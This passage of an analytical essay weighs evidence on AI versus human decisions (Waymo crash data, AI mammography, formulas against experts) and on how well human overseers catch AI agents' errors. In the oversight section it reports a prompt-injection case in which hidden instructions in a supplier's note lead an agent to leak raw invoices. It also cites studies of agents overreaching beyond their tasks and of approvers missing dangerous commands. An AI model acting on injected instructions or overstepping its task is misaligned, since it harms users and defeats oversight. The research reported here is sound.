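| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Waymo's figure for human drivers is two and a half times the IIHS figure. Waymo adds an estimate for the injury crashes that people don't report, about a third of the total, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, but they left out Waymo's minor crashes. The two methods still produce almost the same percentage, which is reassuring.

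Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. Its rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there.

### Better than which drivers?

One objection to the human benchmark is that Waymo has driven mostly on slow urban streets, as the engineer Henry Liu points out in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). Both comparisons exclude freeways, but that may not be enough to make them fair. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

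Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes from all the driverless operators with human ones. Someone was injured in 14 percent of crashes with an empty driverless car, 44 percent with an occupied one and 66 percent with a human driver. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity. They can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because its rate of crashes in which any airbag went off was also 82 percent lower, and airbags can go off in an empty car, as The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out.

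The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two tougher standards, a driver who is always alert and safety researcher Phil Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who would slow down outside a crowded school. To match Waymo, such a driver would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's. That may be possible, but the rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

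The average driver is the right comparison for the argument about bodies, because drowsiness, drunkenness and rage all come with having a body. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the president of the IIHS describes human drivers as people "who can be impaired or drowsy". A benchmark that excluded drowsy, drunk or enraged drivers would include the benefits of the body's warnings but leave out the crashes the body causes.

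A more serious difficulty is that remote staff help Waymo's cars when they get stuck, and according to Zipper the full extent of this help isn't known. A remote helper could hardly prevent a crash that develops in a second, but might keep a car out of a situation that leads to one. The record also covers only Waymo, not driverless cars in general. In 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise, whose driving system also had no body, dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet.

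Two comparisons of fatal crash data disagree on whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and neither can settle the question. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of cars waiting at a light. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the Waymo from behind, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Matthew Raifman, a researcher Zipper interviewed, divides the miles by the deaths and gets a worse rate than the human average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument objects that this counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo but counts only deaths for human drivers. It estimates that human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which would make Waymo's record slightly better.

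Both sides accept that two crashes are too few to judge by. If human drivers average one death per 80 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death before its owner could be reasonably confident that it had a lower death rate. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

### Reading mammograms

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that arrangement or screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

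*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's latest results on cancers that doctors found after screening had missed them, either before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* calls this a 12 percent reduction, but the difference is between roughly 82 cancers and 93, and could easily be chance. The trial was meant to establish that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

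Earlier results from the same trial showed 44 percent less reading work and 29 percent more cancers detected at screening, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Epocrates reports that both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so false alarms didn't rise. Screening found about 76 extra cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Some of the extra cancers were probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. Finding those early may help the woman or may lead to treatment she didn't need, and longer follow-up would be needed to tell which.

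In the MASAI trial, AI replaced one of the two human readers for most women in the AI group. This is good evidence that a second human reader isn't always necessary, but the trial didn't test screening without radiologists.

### A consultation without a doctor

In a 2025 trial in *Nature* with much less human involvement, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google tested AMIE, a language model that questions patients and suggests diagnoses. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE made more accurate diagnoses, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The actors judged 26 measures, including politeness and empathy, and preferred AMIE on 25.

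Doctors rarely meet new patients by text chat, and this format removed most of what a body might contribute, such as the gut feeling a doctor might get from seeing that a patient is grey and sweating. The trial therefore shows that a system without a body can take a history and reason from it better than doctors working under an unusual handicap. It doesn't show that AMIE would do better in an emergency room. The patients were also actors, so a wrong answer couldn't hurt anyone.

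### Formulas against experts

The idea that a machine's consistency can beat human intuition is much older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas, such as forecasts of which students would succeed or which prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

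William Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2000 from 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In many studies, the two were about equal. The experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, where one would expect a gut feeling about a person to help.

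In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found a reason for the formulas' success. He used psychologists' diagnoses from a personality test to build a formula imitating each psychologist. Most of these formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because a formula, unlike a person, gives identical cases the same diagnosis.

Suppose a loan officer has a sensible rule whose scores correlate with repayment at 0.5. Her mood or the previous applicant also influences her, so her actual ratings correlate with the rule's scores at only 0.8. If those influences are unrelated to repayment, her ratings will correlate with repayment at 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The bank would therefore predict repayment better by applying her rule mechanically than by relying on her ratings.

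But some of her departures from the rule may be good hunches. If the departures correlate with repayment at *h*, her accuracy is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × *h*

(The 0.6 is there because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.) She matches her own rule when *h* is about 0.17 and beats it when *h* is higher. So her gut feelings only need to be somewhat better than noise to be worth having, but Grove's results suggest that experts' hunches often aren't.

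Later research has made the claim more precise. Daniel Kahneman distrusted expert intuition, while Gary Klein had spent years studying firefighters and nurses who relied on it. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person gets enough feedback to learn. In a short experiment that Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues reported in 2020, people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial algorithm if they heard after each case whether they had been right, but did worse without that feedback.

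In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues extended the comparison to a high-stakes decision, using records of bail hearings in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could either reduce missed court dates by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 percent fewer people without increasing missed dates. As with refused parole, the records don't show whom the judges jailed unnecessarily. The researchers addressed this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but their figures come from simulated decisions.

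More powerful methods don't always help, because no algorithm can find what determines an outcome in records that don't contain it. In a 2020 study led by Matthew Salganik, 160 teams used detailed records of thousands of families to predict how the children's lives would turn out. The best machine-learning models were only slightly better than a simple formula with four factors, and none was very accurate.

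### What the successes share

These tasks are all fairly narrow, and someone can eventually check whether each decision was right. The last row of the table is there for contrast.

| Task | What counts as an error | When people find out | Opportunities to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | A crash | At once | Hundreds of millions of miles |
| Mammograms | A missed cancer or a false alarm | Within about two years | Over 100,000 women in one trial |
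| Text consultations | A diagnosis that doesn't match the scenario | At once | Unlimited simulated patients |
| Bail | A missed court date | Within months, if the judge released the defendant | Hundreds of thousands of cases |
| Nuclear warning | A false alarm believed, or a real attack dismissed | Within minutes | A few false alarms |

Meehl gave an example of how a formula could fail. Suppose it predicts with 90 percent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Spotting such an exception takes general knowledge rather than a gut feeling. People tend to see exceptions where there are none, which is partly why their overrides often make predictions worse. Still, a system trained on ordinary cases may have no way to represent the fact that makes a case exceptional.

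Driverless cars have a similar problem with school buses. US drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past. Waymo said it had fully installed a software fix by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents reported to the regulator happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a further inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so comparing crash rates would not reveal the problem.

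Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but a single software update can give every car in an automated fleet the same fault. Shared faults make a good average record less reassuring. Suppose human drivers in some country kill 100 people a year, and an automated fleet would kill 20 but also has a 1 percent chance each year of a shared fault that kills 10,000. The fleet's expected toll is 120 deaths a year, which is worse than the human toll. But there is about a 90 percent chance that the fleet's first ten years would pass without the shared fault, and during those years it would look five times safer than human drivers.

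### Decisions nobody gets to practise

When the worst outcome is rare, researchers can sometimes study a milder one. The Argument, for example, uses airbag deployments and serious injuries to judge how Waymo's cars will compare on deaths. That is reasonable for driving, because minor and fatal crashes often have similar causes. A milder version of nuclear war is much harder to find. A system could correctly dismiss thousands of simulated false alarms and still fail on a real one if its designers hadn't imagined the cause.

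New situations are also easier to handle when there is a safe default. A robotaxi that doesn't understand what is happening can usually stop. Many of Waymo's stopped when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, and they jammed major intersections, which was a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. But a commander with minutes to respond to a missile warning may believe that waiting is as dangerous as acting.

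It is possible to learn from an irreversible mistake. A missed cancer may be irreversible for the woman who has it, but the screening programme can use the mistake to do better for the next 100,000 women. The successes depend on this kind of correction, which isn't possible when a single error could mean there are no later cases.

None of this shows that people are better at such decisions. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to human intuition as much as to algorithms, and a nuclear crisis doesn't meet them. People can apply general knowledge to an unfamiliar problem, as Petrov did when he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. But that is a single case, and such decisions are too rare for either people or machines to have a track record.

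## How well human overseers catch errors

When a decision is too rare or too grave for anyone to build up a track record, people usually check what the machine proposes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in real use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Human review seems to be an easy answer to the argument that good judgment depends on a body, since a reviewer who has one ought to be able to correct the machine's mistakes before they take effect.

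Human oversight catches an AI system's errors in time only if the overseer notices that something may be wrong, understands what the system is doing, judges whether it is mistaken, has the power to stop it, and acts before the harm is done.

### Five steps to a correction

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), described industrial operators whose job had shrunk to watching automatic controls. Laboratory studies had found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so a slow leak shows up only when they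 can no longer keep up.

Noticing an action does little to help an overseer who can't tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent asking to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and it then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the overseer can't see the problem unless she knows how the agent made the file.

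A full record of an AI agent's steps helps only if somebody checks it against the actual results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket showed only two. In 10 of 12 attempts, participants working with the agent miscalculated how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

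Automation bias affects the next step, judging whether the system is mistaken. It takes two forms. In an omission error, the overseer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, she follows a recommendation that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on commission errors. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent.

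Bainbridge's deeper concern was that if an organisation installs a machine because it judges better than the operator, the operator can hardly use their own judgment to tell which of its decisions are bad. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That goes a little too far, because someone can be worse than a machine on average and still catch particular mistakes. For example, anyone who looked at the mugs of coffee that the vision models got wrong could have seen the errors.

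An overseer who spots a mistake still needs the power to stop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an office that ignores objections by default. Overseers who do have power may not use it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals choose between applicants for jobs or loans. About two-thirds received AI advice that they were free to ignore. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

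Finally, overseers need enough time to respond. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels less than its own length in that time. The operator had been looking at her phone, but no driver could have responded to that alert. Bainbridge had already argued that if a failure in an industrial plant develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and that if engineers can't achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

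Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, writes for the Modern War Institute that as AI speeds up military decisions, commanders have less time to understand the system's logic. He adds that the person working with such a system rarely has enough expertise to audit it.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone.

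The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Two tasks that the same researchers set illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
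| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

This is a problem for human oversight as a safeguard, because organisations have most reason to hand over a decision when the machine is better at it than their staff. However, results varied widely between experiments, all of which predate the current generation of models. The experiments also mostly measured overall performance, so the meta-analysis can't show whether a human-AI combination that makes slightly more mistakes still prevents the worst ones.

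### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

A conscientious reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects half the errors and overrides 5 percent of the 980 correct decisions. Ten of the original errors remain, but the reviewer has added 49 new ones, raising the total from 20 to 59.

The general condition needs three quantities:

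- *e* is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, here 0.02.
- *h* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches and puts right, here 0.5.
- *f* is the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides, here 0.05.

For each decision, she removes *h* · *e* errors on average and adds *f* · (1 − *e*). So oversight reduces the number of errors only if

*h* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*)

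In the example, the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.049. Better detection alone can't make the left side larger, because even if she caught all 20 errors, she would still add 49 new ones. If she kept catching half of them, she would have to override fewer than one in 98 correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors.

The condition implies that she helps only when the system's error rate is above *f* / (*f* + *h*), or about 9 percent. If the system's error rate falls from 15 percent to 2 percent, she goes from helping to doing harm, even though she works the same way as before.

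Counting all errors equally is often a mistake, though. Let *k* be the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a wrongful override. Oversight then reduces the total cost if

*k* · *h* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*)

The reviewer in the example is worth having if a missed error does more than 4.9 times as much harm as a wrongful override. Suppose the reviewer checks targets for missile strikes, and an override means waiting for a newer photograph. A missed error may mean a strike on a school, as at Minab, so *k* is very large and even a mediocre reviewer is well worth the delay. *k* is much harder to estimate for a nuclear warning, because the reviewer could wrongly dismiss a real attack.

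### Approving what an agent does

Two experiments from 2026 measured both *h* and *f* for people who approve the actions of AI agents.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and approved 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

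Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55 percent of the unsafe actions. The fullest of the four interfaces showed the user's original instruction, the history of the file and a sentence explaining what the action would do when combined with earlier steps. With it, people approved 24.2 percent of the unsafe actions, but they also refused more of the legitimate ones.

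The last two columns apply the break-even condition to these results.

| Arrangement | Errors caught (*h*) | Correct actions stopped (*f*) | Error rate above which review reduces errors | *k* needed if 2% of actions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50% | 5% | 9% | 4.9 |
| Yan, approving every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 9% | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16% | 9.1 |
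| Hossain and colleagues, fullest interface | 75.8% | 14.2% | 16% | 9.2 |

The better interface hardly changed the break-even point, because wrongful refusals rose in proportion to the errors caught. It would still be preferable where mistakes are very harmful, because it would stop about 15 of 20 unsafe actions, compared with 9 for the conventional prompt.

These rates may not hold in ordinary use. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study and half of those in Hossain and colleagues' study were wrong, and people who rarely see an error probably refuse fewer actions, good or bad. Hossain and colleagues also had only 20 people per interface. Yan's definition of overreach is strict, too. It includes an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people allowed and many travellers would welcome.

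The lowest detection rate comes from a much larger experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes software and, in manual mode, asks permission to run commands. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and in each session replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

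Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this, since it was making the automated checker the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and the company gives no matching figures for safe commands wrongly blocked, so the experiment gives *h* but not *f*. But these limitations can't easily explain such a large gap between the testers and the checker, which has no body.

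The checker let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, about 5 percent. If a person had reviewed every command along with the checker, the combined detection rate would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. For a second layer of review, the relevant *h* is the share of the remaining errors that it catches, which can be much lower than its share of all errors.

People may approve so much because they want to get on with their work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Some people stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 incident reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

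Letting people set rules in advance did not work as a remedy in Yan's study. Another 35 participants set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask first or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about overreach, they approved it two-thirds of the time. People who set no rules and were asked to approve every action approved overreach 40 percent of the time. Overall, the rule-writers blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. They felt about as much in control as everyone else, so an overseer's sense of control is weak evidence of how much control she has.

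### Green's objection and the reply

The policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Drawing on results like these, he argued that the policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that in practice they can't. He thinks the policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency that might have had to abandon one can defend it by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, he argues, the policies shift blame to the frontline worker who approved the output and away from those who bought or designed the system.

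The Herzberg case fits the second part of his argument. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision but did not identify her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator was still at fault for looking at her phone, but Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that almost anyone would eventually do badly at the job Uber had given her.

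Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators did catch the machine's errors in some studies, and that much depends on design. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and the right intentions. If supervising a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, even a conscientious supervisor lacks the necessary self-control. On this view, the experiments mostly show what happens when organisations give people oversight jobs that nobody could do well.

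The reply is convincing about what oversight could achieve, and the bird-identification result shows that people and machines can do well together. It is a weaker defence of existing rules. If oversight works only under four demanding conditions, merely requiring a person to be present doesn't secure it. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions are what make someone morally responsible, so an overseer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent an error isn't responsible for it. This supports Green's complaint about blame.

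Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan. The break-even condition suggests that this evidence should include more than the number of errors reviewers catch, because an agency can't tell from that number alone whether they are helping.

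### What helps people catch more

Among ways to help overseers catch errors, giving them independent information has the best support. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three models from other companies or families rated the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

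By contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. That makes sense if most of them came from the same AI that made the recommendation, because they could repeat its errors. An independent source is more useful for catching those errors. Other language models are an imperfect check, because models that learned from similar texts may share a mistake.

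A person can also be the independent source if she forms her opinion without seeing the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models for more than 2,100 written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses gave more accurate results than either alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw the AI's rating while reading the scan, which made it easy for them to repeat its errors.

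Time and information are hard to separate in the experiments. People took a median of 16 seconds over each decision with Hossain's conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the fullest interface, which also gave them much more information. Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from providing more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence saved some time compared with a chronological log and seemed to reduce unsafe approvals a little further, but that extra reduction could be chance. When another 12 people tested a redesigned interface from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, they found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate overall, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

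There is limited evidence that training helps overseers catch errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Errors planted in the AI output for three of six cases still lowered their diagnostic scores by about 14 points. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough. Bainbridge recommended regular practice on a simulator or at the real controls, because skills fade without use. The last irony she described was that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

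Lower caseloads ought to help, given how far the Claude Code testers' detection rate fell over a session. One way to lower them is to send reviewers only the decisions in which the system has low confidence. Suppose the system in the worked example flags 100 of its 1,000 decisions, including 16 of its 20 errors. The same reviewer now catches 8 errors and wrongly overrides about 4 correct decisions, so the total number of errors drops from 20 to 16 instead of rising to 59. Her skill hasn't changed, but 16 percent of the decisions she sees are now wrong, well above her break-even rate of 9 percent. She never sees the 4 errors about which the system was confident, so the success of this method depends on how well the system's confidence predicts its accuracy.

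Two systems can be about equally accurate and need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's to reach the same reliability.

None of these experiments tested protection for people who object. The case for it rests on histories such as Robodebt, where superiors dismissed errors that staff had seen, and on older research about obedience. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had volunteers give what they believed were electric shocks to a man whenever he answered a question wrongly. In a standard version, about 65 percent continued to the highest voltage. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 10 percent went that far. Seeing someone else object evidently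 makes it much easier to object, though Milgram's volunteers weren't risking their jobs.

### An overseer who sees only a screen

Most of the overseers in these studies saw text, tables or scans and never met anyone their decisions affected. Like the doctors who saw patients only by text chat, they could not use much of what a body might contribute. An officer approving a list of coordinates has no face or voice to react to. She also seldom learns how earlier strikes turned out, so any hunch she has about the list is based on little feedback.

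A human overseer who works at a screen still gets bored after half an hour, gets tired after fifty prompts, and wants to go home. In this position, having a body may well be a net disadvantage for catching errors.

Bringing her closer to the people affected might change that. When Milgram put the man receiving the shocks in the same room as the volunteer, the share of volunteers who continued to the end fell from about 65 to 40 percent. It fell to 30 percent when the volunteer had to press the man's hand onto a metal plate. Some volunteers have since said they doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the pattern still suggests that people find it harder to hurt someone they can see and touch. Automation can also weaken operators' sense of responsibility for what happens, according to Green's article.

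But Milgram measured reluctance to cause harm, and an overseer also has to tell which harmful decisions are mistaken. The radiologist Yehonatan Turner came closer to testing that in 2008, when he attached patients' photographs to their scans. Radiologists reported feeling more empathy. Three months later they reread 81 scans in which they had found something unexpected, this time without the photographs, and failed to report about 80 percent of those findings. But some drop on a second reading was almost inevitable even with the photographs, because Turner picked the scans for their unexpected findings.

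Meeting people can also mislead. Experts did relatively worse against formulas when they had interviewed the person, and the jury that wrongly convicted Seema Misra had watched her give evidence. But Gaudeul's professionals discriminated even though they saw each applicant only as a table of characteristics such as age, income and nationality. The study had no group who met the applicants, so it can't show whether meeting them would have made the professionals fairer.

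A direct test would give overseers the same AI decisions, randomly assign some of them to meet the people concerned, and count both the errors they caught and the correct decisions they overturned. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Milgram's results give some reason to expect that meeting the people would raise both numbers. A parole officer who has met a prisoner's children may fight harder against a wrongful refusal, but may also release someone dangerous. If both numbers rose in the same proportion, the meeting would be worthwhile only where a missed error does far more harm than a wrongful override. That is plausible for executions and air strikes, where an override usually means waiting, but much less so for child protection, where leaving a child at home can be fatal.

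## Designing correction into delegated authority

A human approver at a screen is only one of the checks an organisation can put around an AI system. Each part of a feedback loop can come from outside the system, and none requires the system to have a body. An independent sensor can expose a false reading, audits and complaints can show the results of decisions, a stop mechanism can halt the system when an error is found, and liability gives somebody a reason to keep these checks working.

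### A second measurement

An independent sensor helps if it measures the same thing in a different way and something compares the two readings before anyone acts on them. The redesigned 737 MAX, for example, compares the readings from its two vanes. The designer also has to decide what the system should do when the readings differ, and the safest choice is usually to stop.

A second sensor is a weaker check on the first when the same cause can make both wrong. If two sensors are each wrong once in 1,000 readings and their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong together about once in a million readings. If one fault in ten comes from something that affects both, such as ice, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 readings, a hundred times as often. A second targeting database copied from the first would provide no check on its entries, however many officers consulted it.

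### Auditing the results

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Auditors review a random 0.5 percent of all decisions and recognise 60 percent of the errors they see.

- The system makes 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 wrong decisions a day.
- The auditors see 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 of them.
- They detect 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of them.

The first detection therefore comes after about 3.3 days on average, when the system has made about 330 wrong decisions. There is about a 5 percent chance of no detection in ten days, by which time the system will have made about 1,000 wrong decisions.

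If *s* is the share of decisions that auditors review and *h* is the share of errors they recognise, the average number of wrong decisions up to the first detection is

1 / (*s* × *h*)

The result of this formula doesn't depend on the number of decisions a day or the error rate. A more accurate system takes longer to make 330 mistakes, but it still makes about 330 before auditors find one. Reviewing 5 percent of decisions instead of 0.5 percent would cut that total to about 33 mistakes.

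A delay like this may be tolerable if the errors are reversible. If the system has sent 330 people the wrong bill, the company can refund them, provided the auditors work out what caused the error they found and search for the others. A single irreversible decision needs a check beforehand, because the audit has only a 0.3 percent chance of catching that particular error and would catch it only after the harm.

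Audits also depend on finding out how decisions turned out. To check its refusals, a bank can lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise turn down and see who repays, accepting that some will default.

### Complaints and appeals

Complaints can reveal errors much faster than audits. In the same example, suppose half of the 100 daily errors hurt the person concerned, and one in 20 of those people complains. That makes 2.5 justified complaints a day, about eight times the 0.3 errors that auditors find.

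Correction works only if people know a decision has been made about them and what it was based on, and their complaints reach someone who can reverse it. Someone also has to look for patterns across cases and correct their cause, which the Post Office and Robodebt's officials failed to do.

Complaints reveal only errors that hurt the person complaining, and people who have died can't complain at all. People rarely report receiving too much money, so an agency that relied on complaints alone would gradually become too generous.

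### Automatic stops

Stock exchanges use automatic stops, called circuit breakers, because prices can fall faster than people can meet to decide on a halt. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The breakers tripped on four days in March 2020. They don't require anyone to notice the fall or judge whether it is justified, which human overseers often get wrong.

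The trigger has to measure the right thing. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index was at one point down about 9 percent on the day, which wasn't enough to trip the market-wide breaker then in force. A smaller breaker at the Chicago futures exchange did trip, because it was designed to detect signs that one sale was about to set off a chain of others. It paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and prices then stabilised, according to US regulators' joint report.

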